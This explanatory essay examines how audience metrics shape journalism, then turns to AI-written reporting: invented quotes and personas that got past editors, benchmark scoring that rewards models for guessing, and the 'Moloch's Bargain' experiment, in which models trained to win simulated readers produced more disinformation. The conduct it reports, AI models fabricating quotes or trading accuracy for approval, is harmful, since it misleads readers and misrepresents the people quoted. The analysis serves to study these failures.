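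Christin compared newsrooms in New York and Paris, and by 2014 she had spent more than 400 hours in six online publications. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020) draws on four years of fieldwork and over a hundred interviews. It concentrates on two sites that used the same software, which Christin calls The Notebook (in New York) and LaPlace (in Paris).

Although the French state subsidises the news media heavily, Christin found that writers in Paris fixated on clicks because they saw them as a sign of their influence on public debate (*What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you*, Stanford News, 2018). Writers in New York treated traffic as a technical game that had little to do with their worth as journalists, and left commercial concerns to their editors. French editors, by contrast, used the figures only as a rough guide and felt responsible for publishing important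 articles whatever the traffic, according to the Sydney Review of Books.

Part of the explanation seems to be how the newsrooms divided the work. Ben-Menachem (2026), in *Clickbait Crime News*, sums up Christin's New York newsroom as professionalised and hierarchical, and the Paris one as less hierarchical, with a weaker division of labour. Where editors handle the traffic, writers can more easily keep their own standards. But Christin studied one main site in each country, so it is hard to separate the effects of organisation and national tradition. Christin also lists a site's size, age and finances, and the ages of its staff, among the influences.

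Journalists also don't always treat metrics the way they say they do. Christin noticed that writers who claimed not to care about page views almost always checked whether they were in the top ten. Others wrote for traffic some of the time without letting it dictate all their work, for example by making one article in every five clickbait. In all of these newsrooms, people had some room to interpret the numbers before acting on them, a step that disappears when a model trains directly on audience choice.

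### How Upworthy tested headlines

Interviews and observation can't show exactly which words attract clicks. For that, the best evidence comes from Upworthy, an American site founded in 2012 that found material elsewhere online and repackaged it to reach more people. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, describe how it tested each article:

1. Staff wrote several headlines for the same article and chose the most promising. They combined these with images into "packages".
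2. When somebody's browser requested a page, the software picked one of the packages at random and displayed it as a link to the article.
3. The system counted how many people received each package and how many clicked on it.
4. Editors watched the counts and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They then published one package across the site, occasionally overruling the numbers.

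Each test assigned readers to packages at random, so the groups should have been alike, and any consistent difference in clicks should come from the package. The archive contains 32,487 of these tests from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million views.

For part of that time, Upworthy probably did not assign readers to packages at random. An outside researcher noticed that the packages in some tests had reached suspiciously unequal numbers of people. According to Matias (2024), the likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have stored a page with one package and shown it to everyone for a while, then moved on to the next. Aubin Le Quere and Ebersole, in *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, report that up to 7,004 tests, or 22 percent, were affected. The archive's creators had interviewed the engineers and inspected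 Upworthy's code before publishing the data, but the cache belonged to another company and did not appear in that code. Matias and colleagues alerted the seven teams that had published causal findings from the data, and none of the findings changed materially when the teams left out the doubtful tests.

### Negative words and clicks

The best-known of those findings is from Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They started with 22,743 tests and kept the 12,448 that compared different headlines for the same article. These tests contained 53,699 headlines, which people saw 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. The researchers counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary, and had registered their hypotheses before receiving the main data.

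In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by about 1 percent. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would lift the average click rate from 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. Sad words also raised clicks, while joyful words lowered them. Fearful words reduced clicks slightly and the result for angry words was inconclusive, although the researchers had expected both to attract clicks.

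An editor could not have seen this effect in a single test. The average headline got about 52 clicks, so luck would typically move its click rate up or down by around 14 percent. Detecting a 2.3 percent difference between two headlines would take roughly 30,000 clicks for each. The effect shows up only across thousands of tests combined, and a reward model would learn it the same way.

Click rates differed between whole headlines by much more than the effect of a single word. In a test about a small girl choosing between cartoon children, the headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" got a click rate of 1.10 percent. Another, which mentioned the cartoons and called the girl's answer troubling, got 0.66 percent. The first headline revealed less about the article. Some of the gap may be luck, and one test proves little about headlines in general, but it illustrates how much room editors had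 to choose wording that attracted clicks.

Robertson and colleagues did not measure whether the winning headlines were less accurate, and a negative headline about a bad event may be the more accurate one. Each test also compared ways of presenting the same article, so the results don't show whether Upworthy's writers distorted the articles themselves. The more basic problem is that people click before they read, so whether an article delivers what its headline promises can't affect the click, except through what readers remember of earlier articles.

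Readers may have learned from that experience. Upworthy's click rates fell over time, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new. In 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologised for having "kind of" broken the internet, and in 2016 Facebook announced that it had made such headlines less visible.

### Do clicks cause fabrication?

The cases of Janet Cooke, Stephen Glass, Jayson Blair and Claas Relotius do not fit the simple theory that audience metrics lead reporters to fabricate. Cooke worked for a printed newspaper in 1980. Glass won applause in staff meetings at a small magazine. Blair's paper was still keeping traffic figures from its reporters a decade after he resigned. Relotius wrote when dashboards were common, but witnesses at Der Spiegel described pressure to win prizes. All four pleased their editors, and two also impressed prize juries.

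These cases show that some reporters fabricate even when they aren't paid by the click, but such pay could still affect how many do. The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, since each reporter worked for a prestigious publication and other journalists wanted to examine what went wrong. A blogger who invents a quotation for a 200-word post is unlikely to face an official inquiry.

No published study appears to have measured whether traffic-based pay increases fabrication or factual errors. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest evidence, a field experiment at a Kenyan news site that bought short articles from freelancers, who chose their own topics. From September 2017 to January 2018, 72 randomly chosen writers continued to earn 100 Kenyan shillings, a little under a dollar, per published article. Another 74 were paid by page views. They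 earned nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views, 100 shillings at 800 views, and 12 shillings for each further thousand.

| Outcome | Average with a flat fee | Change with pay per click |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Minutes spent preparing an article | 31 | +8 |
| Share of articles about politics | 35% | +33 points |
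| Share about national, not local, news | 38% | +19 points |
| Editors' rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.69 | −0.04 (no clear change) |

Writers on the new contract published 74 percent fewer articles but roughly doubled their total views. Their headlines contained 17 percent fewer positive words, and their articles became more negative. Hateful or abusive language also seemed to increase, but that result did not hold in all of the researchers' checks. Kenya was in the middle of a disputed presidential election, which gave the writers unusually good material for political articles and may have made the shift larger.

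The editors' ratings were the experiment's closest measure of truth. Editors judged each submission on accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, without knowing how the site paid its writer. The margin of error makes an average fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, which is some evidence against an obvious collapse in standards.

It is weak evidence about fabrication, though, because the editors rated what they could see on the page. The site made only a minimal check before publication, and nobody re-reported the articles to check whether they were true. Editors at The Washington Post and The New Republic would have given the fabricated stories "Jimmy's World" and "Hack Heaven" excellent marks. Writers also had little money to gain from fabricating, since once an article had reached 800 views, another 9,200 paid only 110 shillings, or about a dollar. A contract that paid much more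 for a hit could have had a different effect.

### How traffic pay could weaken checking

Paying journalists for traffic could make errors and inventions harder to catch, even if it doesn't lead anyone to invent more, most directly by encouraging them to publish more in the same time. The Savannah Morning News began paying bonuses for page views around the start of 2014. Its crime reporters stopped writing round-ups of police news and published each item as a separate story, according to American Journalism Review (2014). The change added stories without necessarily adding any reporting.

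The average article on the Kenyan site was 213 words. At the pace Discover allowed its fact-checkers, checking it thoroughly would take about an hour and 40 minutes, more than three times as long as the writer spent preparing it. A site that depends on many cheap articles can't afford that, whether it pays by the click or by the piece.

The Kenyan experiment complicates this argument, because pay per click reduced output there and gave editors fewer articles to read. The difference from Gawker probably lies in who bore the risk. A Gawker writer had a salary, so each extra post was another chance of a hit. A Kenyan freelancer could spend half an hour on an article and earn nothing. Balbuzanov and colleagues found that output fell sharply among writers who disliked risk and hardly at all among those who enjoyed it. Whether traffic pay leads to more articles and less time for each therefore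 depends on what happens to a writer whose article flops.

Timing is a more general problem. On the Kenyan site, 87 percent of an article's views came within two days of publication, and writers were paid every three days. A correction usually takes longer than three days, if it comes at all. Denton once predicted that "the crowd will eventually choose the juicy truth over a heartwarming hoax". That may be true of hoaxes that somebody exposes, but his writers had to meet monthly targets in the meantime.

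Suppose that exaggerating an article brings the writer an extra reward *G*, and that the writer loses *L* if somebody catches it, which happens with probability *d*. Exaggeration pays on average whenever

*G* > *dL*

In Scott Maier's study of ten American newspapers, just under 2 percent of articles with factual errors received a correction. If exaggerations come to light equally rarely, the penalty would have to be 50 times the gain to deter a writer who cared only about money. Few publishers fine anyone for a correction, and none of the pay schemes described here subtracted the views an article gained by being wrong. Being exposed for fabrication ends careers, but most exaggeration falls well short of fabrication.

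High traffic might also protect a writer from questions, much as prizes protected Relotius. Ben-Menachem cites earlier research in which editors praised reporters whose stories drew large audiences and promoted those who went along with the metrics. An editor who has held up a reporter as an example has a reason not to doubt that reporter's work. No one seems to have tested directly whether traffic has this effect.

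Finally, pressure may wear journalists down. In an essay for The American Prospect (2022), Petre argues that journalism of little civic value comes partly from poor working conditions, and that journalists tend to do better work when their jobs are secure, fairly paid and independent. Her fieldwork documents the stress convincingly, but she did not count errors, so the link between stress and accuracy remains an inference.

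### The case for metrics

Journalists can learn things from metrics that they would otherwise get wrong. According to a member of an internal team that studied the Times newsroom, some reporters privately assumed that everyone who bought the paper read their articles. Another reporter wanted to know at which paragraph readers stopped reading, which traffic data could have shown.

Audience metrics can also serve as a check on editors, whose preferences are not always better than the public's. Supporters of metrics argue that readers can now use their clicks to reject the habits of a journalistic elite. Petre's research shows reporters using figures in this way to defend their own judgment. At Der Spiegel, editors wanted perfect scenes while readers were content with facts, so more attention to readers might have reduced the demand for what Relotius invented.

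Clicks are a poor substitute for judgment. In 2013 the digital editor of The Sun, a British tabloid, described software that recommended placing the singer Katy Perry above the election of a new pope. He rejected the recommendation because the pope mattered more. Clicks measure what people open, which may not be the news they consider most important.

One compromise is to let popular articles pay for serious ones. Christin suggests that part of a newsroom could chase traffic to support investigative reporting, and cites BuzzFeed as a site that adopted a mixed model. Gawker had tried something similar in 2012, when its editor, A. J. Daulerio, assigned writers in turn to spend a day posting whatever would attract clicks. According to Nieman Lab, his ground rules banned photo galleries, pornography and racist posts. Such a division limits how many writers feel pressure to attract clicks, but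 the articles written for traffic need at least as much checking as the others.

Another option is to reward reading time. Christin thinks it might suit journalists who want to influence public debate, because it favours articles that people read. It corrects one fault of counting clicks, since a reader who feels cheated by a headline can leave. But a reader who believes an invented scene will stay to the end, so Glass and Relotius would have been well rewarded for reading time. Petre also observed a practical difficulty at Gawker, where bonuses depended on visitor numbers and writers mostly ignored the engaged time shown on their screens.

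Subscriptions depend on a longer relationship with readers, so a publisher that relies on them has more to lose from a scandal. That gives the company a reason to pay for checking, but it doesn't necessarily change an individual writer's incentive, since an invented story may sell subscriptions for months before anyone exposes it. Insider, an online publisher, gave reporters monthly targets for page views, visitors or subscriptions. Digiday reports that some found the system stressful enough to quit, and that it became more confusing as the company emphasized subscriptions more. Neither Digiday's account nor the research on reading time compares error rates before and after a newsroom changed its metric.

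## AI-written reporting that got past editors, 2023 to 2026

Many publications have unknowingly printed chatbot-written interviews with invented people. A chatbot can write one in seconds, whereas Stephen Glass needed a night to forge evidence that the people he had invented were real.

The first well-known cases were clumsy. In 2023 the technology site CNET had to correct AI-produced stories for "very dumb errors", as quoted by PEN America, a free-expression group. Sports Illustrated ran AI-generated stories under fake bylines the same year. In 2024 a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming revealed that a reporter at a rival paper, the Cody Enterprise, was using AI-generated quotes. The Enterprise reviewed its reporter's two months of work and found seven stories with such quotes, Fortune (2024) reports.

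In nearly all the known cases, someone used an ordinary chatbot to write, edit or summarise. None of the accounts mentions a model trained on clicks. The cases are good evidence of what editors miss when false text is plausible, but they can't show what rewarding engagement does to a model.

### The pitch to The Local

In late September 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, asked freelancers for story ideas about health care privatisation. A writer calling herself Victoria Goldiee proposed an article on "membership medicine", subscription plans she compared to Netflix. She had bylines in The Guardian and The Cut, and said she had written for three Canadian publications. She had apparently already interviewed a consultant in Vancouver, a construction worker in Hamilton and a Toronto physician, Danielle Martin. The editors decided to assign her the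 article.

Hune-Brown then looked at her work more closely. He wondered whether she really lived in Toronto, and why she had done so much reporting before anyone had agreed to pay for it. He made several checks over the next two weeks:

1. He searched for her name together with the Canadian publications and found nothing.
2. The magazine asked Martin about the interview. Martin had never heard of Goldiee.
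3. He asked Goldiee for her Canadian articles. She sent a link to a newsletter at The Walrus that did not carry her name, and The Walrus confirmed that she did not write it.
4. He wrote to people she had quoted in other publications, and several denied having spoken to her.
5. He arranged a video call, which she changed to a voice call ten minutes before it began. She said that her personal assistant had talked to Martin. When he mentioned a professor who denied giving her an interview, she hung up.

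Martin's answer was the most useful, because Goldiee had no control over it. Questions to Goldiee mostly produced new explanations. Hune-Brown also noticed formulaic phrases in the pitch, such as "It is timely because of", but only when he reread it after becoming suspicious.

Dozens of articles had appeared under Goldiee's name since 2022. Four publications removed one after Hune-Brown contacted them.

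| Publication | Article | What Hune-Brown learned |
|---|---|---|
| Outrider, a non-profit | Climate change memes, with quotes from two academics | One had not spoken to any reporter about the research and worked in a different field. He could find nobody who matched the description of the other |
| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland | Rural law firms, with quotes from residents, a lawyer, a professor and a government minister | The professor had not spoken to Goldiee, and the lawyer appeared to be fictitious |
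| Dwell, a design magazine | Neglected corners of the home, with quotes from ten leading designers and architects | Three denied any contact, either personally or through a representative |
| The Guardian | A first-person essay about discovering music in England, with no quotes | She had described herself elsewhere as American, and as living in Toronto and Nigeria |

The website PS had already taken down two of Goldiee's articles. Its former editor recalled that they borrowed far too heavily from work published elsewhere, and said Hune-Brown was the third editor to ask him about her in a couple of months. Each editor had to discover the problem separately, much as different departments of The New York Times had each dealt with Jayson Blair's corrections.

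The invented quotes sounded plausible even to the people they were attributed to. Elaine Sutherland, the Scottish professor, said that hers was "the sort of thing I might say". Joshua King, who edits the Scottish journal, said the quotes raised no red flags because they were what he would have expected from those people. Invented quotes can therefore easily get past an editor who checks only whether they sound right.

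Even asking the person quoted does not always settle whether a quote is real. Sally Augustin, quoted in the Dwell article, could find no messages from Goldiee but was not certain that they had never spoken, and she was happy with the words attributed to her. An editor would do better to ask the writer for a recording, or for an email that the person quoted can find in their own inbox.

The denials are strong evidence that Goldiee's articles contained fabricated quotes. Hune-Brown inferred that a language model wrote the articles because the phrasing was stilted and they mixed untraceable ordinary people with real experts whose job titles were slightly wrong, which is typical of such models. The inference is reasonable, but Goldiee has not confirmed it. Some of her work was genuine, since the actor Nico Santos's publicist said that he had given her an interview.

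The motive was probably money, whether a person or an AI wrote the quotes. Outrider says it pays $1,000 per article, and Dwell's rates start at 50 cents a word. For an honest freelancer, interviewing ten leading designers about corners would hardly be worth the fee. That mismatch between the work and the fee was a clue an editor could have noticed without contacting anyone.

Hune-Brown had asked for stories where "health and money collide", and he suspected that the pitch appealed to him because a model had written it by reworking his request. A model could do this without being trained on his preferences, because he had stated them in the call for pitches.

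### Checking the person instead of the text

By August 2025, at least six publications had printed articles by "Margaux Blanchard". That month, *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that most of the articles named people whose details nobody could verify. Wired had published one about couples who married inside video games such as Minecraft. Its research desk could have checked the article, but Wired did not put it through a proper fact-check.

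Wired became suspicious because Blanchard could not supply enough information for its payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both rated it as probably written by a human. According to Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, the magazine retracted the article only after looking closely at its details. If Wired was right that a model wrote the article, both detectors were wrong. Even a perfect detector could not have shown whether the couples in the article existed, which the editors needed to know.

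Payment records also exposed a columnist at the Mississippi Free Press, whose invoice carried a different name, and expense reports had helped to expose Blair. Accounting records are useful because a writer who has worked hard on a convincing article may not have thought about them. But this safeguard depends on luck, because the invoice usually arrives after publication and a fabricator with a working bank account would pass the check.

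Blanchard also gave one editor an unusually clear warning when she said she would interview a person who existed only in a hypothetical example. The editor, who works for a longform magazine and asked Tobitt for anonymity, had included the example in a rejection of Blanchard's pitch to show what the magazine wanted.

Other editors had relied on a writer's earlier bylines. In 2026 several Canadian publications removed articles by "Daniel Robson", apparently an AI-generated persona. Les Perreaux, the editor of Policy Options, had accepted an article partly because Robson had already been published elsewhere. Perreaux called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential" (quoted in Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*). The prize juries that honoured Claas Relotius had at least relied on a real checking department, whereas an editor who trusts a byline may be relying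 on another editor who trusted an earlier one.

Articles can also get past editors through intermediaries they trust. OpenAI found that users of ChatGPT accounts originating in Iran had placed almost 100 articles under seven false bylines with about a dozen outlets. The publisher of a weekly newspaper in Florida received one of them from a small think tank that regularly sent him columns. He did not verify the author because he knew the think tank.

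An honest reporter can quote a fake source. Press Gazette found that publications including Forbes, Vice and Glamour had quoted a supposed art therapist from Cyprus more than 30 times in a few months, although there was no sign of her practice online. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her profile after finding that her details were false. A checker could not detect the fake from the reporter's notes or a reply from the expert's own e-mail address, and would have to confirm her identity with a clinic, a professional register or a colleague.

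An article's facts can also check out when its writer is an impostor. In June 2026 the journal Science published an article about heartbeats and the brain by someone posing as Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that the impostor relied heavily on AI, based on an analysis of the pitch and first draft with the detection tool Pangram. Editors and sources had dealt with the impostor only by e-mail. The sources were real, so a checker who contacted them could have confirmed much of the article.

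Columbia Journalism Review calls the published article accurate, which may be slightly generous. Science found no specific errors, but it found that two of the quotes had appeared in earlier articles by other writers. The editors learned of the deception three months later, when one of them saw the real Williams's warnings online. She had posted them because editors at several other science magazines had asked her about suspicious pitches.

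Many of the new rules adopted after these cases concern the writer's identity. The Ottawa Citizen, which had published Robson three times, now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist and pose for a photograph. Science plans to speak to writers by telephone or video, although its managing news editor doubts that this is a perfect check. The Local has not made another public call for pitches. Hune-Brown said in Nuñez's *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* that The Local has also added an AI clause to its contracts and made its fact-checking stricter.

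Identity checks should work against invented personas, but they disadvantage newcomers. Brendan Maher, the features editor at Nature, told Columbia Journalism Review, "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me." Identity checks also don't catch a real writer who submits invented material. Janet Cooke, Glass and Blair all fabricated stories while working in the same offices as their editors.

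### Five rounds of editing and 26 bad quotes

The real Caroline Williams saw the draft the impostor had sent to Science. She called it clunky and badly written, and said several rounds of editing had made it publishable. The editors had therefore removed some of the signs that might have made a reader suspicious.

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about the effects of AI on truth, had even more editing, with five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, according to his article *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026). He had used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. Five days after publication in May 2026, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quote. Rosenbaum later discovered that 26 quotes did not hold up when checked.

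The Times contacted people whom the book quoted. Its report, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, describes several kinds of fault:

- **An invented remark.** The technology journalist Kara Swisher had never said that an AI model was like a mirror of our morality.
- **Invented passages from a real book.** Two quotes that Rosenbaum attributed to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett were not in it. She also said they were wrong.
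- **A real remark with the wrong source.** Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- **A half-real quote.** Lee McIntyre, a philosopher, confirmed the first part but had not said the second part verbatim. He thought the ideas in his quotes were consistent with his work.

Editing for prose does not show whether quotes are real, because the evidence is not in the manuscript. An editor can tell from the page whether a sentence is clear, repeats an earlier point or supports the argument, but has to open Barrett's book to find out whether she wrote the words attributed to her. Quotes may even get less attention than the sentences around them, since editors are not supposed to reword them. An invented quote also tends to suit the argument unusually well, so editors have little reason to question it.

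Rosenbaum's editors challenged some citations. He says they caught obvious errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, but some plausible ones survived. This kind of editing can make a text look more reliable than it is, because it removes the clumsy inventions that might have prompted a full check and leaves the convincing ones.

The half-real quote would have been especially easy to miss, because somebody who searched for its opening words would have found a genuine source and might have stopped there. Rosenbaum also says AI altered some quotes during editing. He has an interest in blaming the software, but if he is right, a quote could have become false after somebody checked it. A checker would have to work from the final text, after the last use of AI.

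A small sample would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. The book has more than 400 citations. Suppose that it had 400 quotes, of which 26 were bad, and that a checker compared 20 of them, chosen at random, with their original sources. The chance of finding at least one bad quote would be about

1 − (1 − 26/400)^20 ≈ 74 percent

If the book contained fewer than 400 quotes, the chance would be higher. Finding one would give the publisher a reason to check every quote before printing, though it would not fix the other 25.

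### Why language models invent quotes

A language model writes by continuing a text in a likely way. After the words "as Swisher wrote", a likely continuation is a sentence like the ones Swisher writes, and adding quotation marks does not make the model copy her actual words. A huge number of word sequences would be plausible there, but only one would be an accurate quotation.

This explains why so many people thought that quotes they had never said sounded like them. It also explains why the quotes are often bland; Swisher, for example, complained that ChatGPT had made her sound stuffy.

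Giving a model the original document makes accurate quotation easier, but does not guarantee it. In 2026 a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica pasted a software engineer's blog post into ChatGPT and ended up with a paraphrase, which he published as direct quotes without checking them against the online post. The New York Times also published a false quotation, in which the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre used the word "turncoats". An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The Times took more than two weeks to correct the error.

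Models can also make up quotes when they don't receive the source document. A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier article, but the article never reached the tool, which made up both the experts and their quotes.

A freelance journalist found fabricated quotes in 15 of 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. Vandermeersch later said he had worked from AI summaries and should have presented the words as paraphrases. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people he misquoted replies that a paraphrase needs an original, and these remarks had none. One post quoted eight people from a special issue of the magazine, though none of them appeared in it. The objection is sound, and it matters in practice because a checker can trace a paraphrase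 back to what the person did say.

Training and testing can make guessing worse. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, argues that most major tests give credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones, which encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer costs a point, the average score from guessing becomes

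*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Guessing is then the better choice only when *p* is above one half. The chance of guessing the exact wording of an obscure quote is close to zero, so even a small penalty would make it better to decline. A similar problem can arise when human raters compare two responses. If they cannot check a quote, they may prefer the response that contains one to the response that admits to having none. This could plausibly explain some invented quotes, but none of the newsroom cases provides evidence for it.

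The firm's own test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), penalises wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guessed wrongly instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly.

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
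| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High effort | 4% | October 2026 |

The Gemini figures also appear in the current rankings from Artificial Analysis. The other two come from the firm's articles *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly, so a rate of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of all its answers were false. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59 percent would mean that it gave about 24 wrong answers and declined 16 times. At 4 percent, it would give one or two wrong answers and decline the other 38 or 39 questions. A model could also reach zero by declining every question, so the firm publishes a separate score that rewards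 correct answers too.

The test consists of factual questions, so an editor can't use these rates to estimate how many quotes in an AI-written article are likely to be false. But the gap between 4 and 59 percent suggests that frequent guessing by language models is avoidable.

### Fifty stories a day

AI also lets one person publish far more than anyone can check. A single reporter published at least 52 articles on the business site Quartz on October 8, 2026, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories* (Waugh, 2026). Waugh estimates that the reporter wrote around 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Quartz's openly labelled AI newsroom had attracted attention in January 2025 for publishing 22 articles in one day, according to *AI-generated articles appearing on Quartz* (Roush,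 2025).

The evidence for AI assistance is the volume of articles and the ratings from a detection tool, which judged two of them entirely AI-generated and a third mostly so. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, cautions that such tools cannot prove how somebody wrote an article, and that volume is little guide to accuracy. The volume does raise the question of how much checking the articles could have received.

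At one hour of checking per story, 50 stories a day need 50 hours of checking, or more than six people working eight-hour shifts. One full-time checker could cover about one story in six. An hour is also a modest allowance, since 20,000 words would take about 160 hours, or 20 people, at the magazine Discover's pace. The reporter could not have done the checking either, because 52 articles in an eight-hour day leave just over nine minutes for each, including the writing.

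Rewrites are quicker to check because the checker can compare them with the original articles, but this comparison will not catch a mistake in the original. Mashable and Fast Company both followed up Wired's article about weddings in Minecraft, and a checker who compared their versions with Wired's would have found that everything matched.

Some publishers evidently did not read the final text. An April 2026 article on the site Space Daily opened with a chatbot's statement that it had all the verified sources it needed and would now write the article. The site's owner, Brown Brothers Media, later admitted that its publications had used bylines that did not identify real people.

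Checking AI-written text can be practical even at high volume. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende, where reporters write 15 to 20 stories a day and AI produces a short version of each. The reporter spends between a few seconds and a couple of minutes checking the short version, and an editor spends another minute or two. About one in ten needs a fix. At four minutes each, 50 checks would take about three hours and 20 minutes.

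These are one editor's estimates, not measurements, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre. The explanation is still convincing. The reporter has just written the story and knows what the summary should contain, while someone checking an unfamiliar article has to find out the facts first.

Automated checking may reduce the work further. At Norway's largest newspaper, VG, and other newsrooms using the same system, one model suggests headlines and other details for new articles, and a second model checks them before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. Both newspapers check AI text against a story that a journalist has already reported. Neither check establishes whether that story is true, so a faithful summary of Glass's fabricated "Hack Heaven" would pass.

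## An experiment that trained models to win audiences

As far as anyone knows, nobody had trained the chatbots behind the false quotes in newsrooms on clicks or likes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of such training. They trained two language models to win over an audience with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts about the news, and counted how often the text they wrote went beyond its source. The posts are closest to reporting, because the models worked from a news article and had instructions to stick to the facts.

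### How the training worked

El and Zou took their articles from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, using 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each training article:

1. The model wrote two competing posts, reasoning in writing before each one. The prompt asked for a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".
2. Twenty simulated readers saw both posts, but not the article. Each one commented on the posts and chose which to "like".
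3. El and Zou kept the post that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the winners, which made similar posts more probable.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated all the readers, using a short biography for each. Some of the biographies describe film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor in *Galaxy Quest*.

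The basic method, rejection fine-tuning, uses only the preferred outputs. If *a* is the article and *w* the winning output, training minimises

loss = −average of log π(*w* | *a*)

where π(*w* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes *w* after reading *a*. The more probable the winning output, the smaller the loss. The formula contains no term for whether the post is true.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the comments each of the 20 readers made to explain their opinion of the two posts. This adds one term per reader to the loss. El and Zou hoped that comments would teach the model more than votes, since a comment can single out the part of a post that worked.

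The training was fairly light. The model only had to beat one other draft, it went through the training articles once, and each run took an hour or two on a single processor.

### Results for the news posts

El and Zou trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They then had each trained model compete against its original version. The excess win rate is the trained model's win rate minus 50 percent, so an excess of 7.5 points means it won 57.5 percent of the time. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether each post contained disinformation or encouraged something unsafe.

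| Model | Training | Excess win rate (points) | Disinformation | Unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen | Preferred posts | +5.44 | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen | Preferred posts and reasons | +7.51 | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama | Preferred posts | +2.82 | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama | Preferred posts and reasons | +2.43 | 5.53% | 1.37% |

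The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, based on Qwen's rate rising from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. In the test set of 1,024 posts, that is a rise from 17 to 49. If we treat the posts as independent, chance would typically move the difference by about eight posts, so it is unlikely to explain an increase of 32. But the 16.3 percent rise in unsafe encouragement, which also appears in the abstract, is only about three posts, and chance could explain it.

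Llama also won more often after training, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent (from about 80 posts to 57). It may have become more accurate, or it may have used fewer numbers, which would also lower the count. The result at least rules out the claim that a model has to become less accurate to win more readers.

El and Zou average the relative changes across both models and both methods and get a 71.1 percent increase in disinformation. In percentage points, the average increase is only about half a point. The relative average is so high because Qwen started from a very low rate, so a few dozen extra posts produced a very large relative increase.

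They also repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's rate rose from 2.70 to 4.79 percent when it learned from reasons as well as choices, but fell to 2.38 percent when it learned from choices alone. Llama's rate fell slightly with both methods. On average, the four trained models' accuracy by this measure barely changed, though all of them won more often.

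The untrained models also scored differently in the two experiments. Qwen scored 1.66 percent in one and 2.70 percent in the other, while Llama scored 7.78 and 5.86 percent. Llama's apparent improvement of 2.25 points is barely larger than the 1.92-point gap between its two starting scores. The paper's margins of error don't cover this kind of variation, because they come from running the judge three times.

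### A post that added two deaths

One of the articles reported that a bombing aimed at the Hazara Shiite community in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people and injured 180. The untrained model's post mentioned a deadly explosion but gave no figures. After training on preferred posts, the model gave both figures correctly. After training on reasons as well, it wrote that the bombing had killed 80.

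A fact-checker or copy editor who compared the post with the article would catch this in under a minute, but the simulated readers never saw the article. Like the juries that gave Claas Relotius prizes, they were judging texts they could not check.

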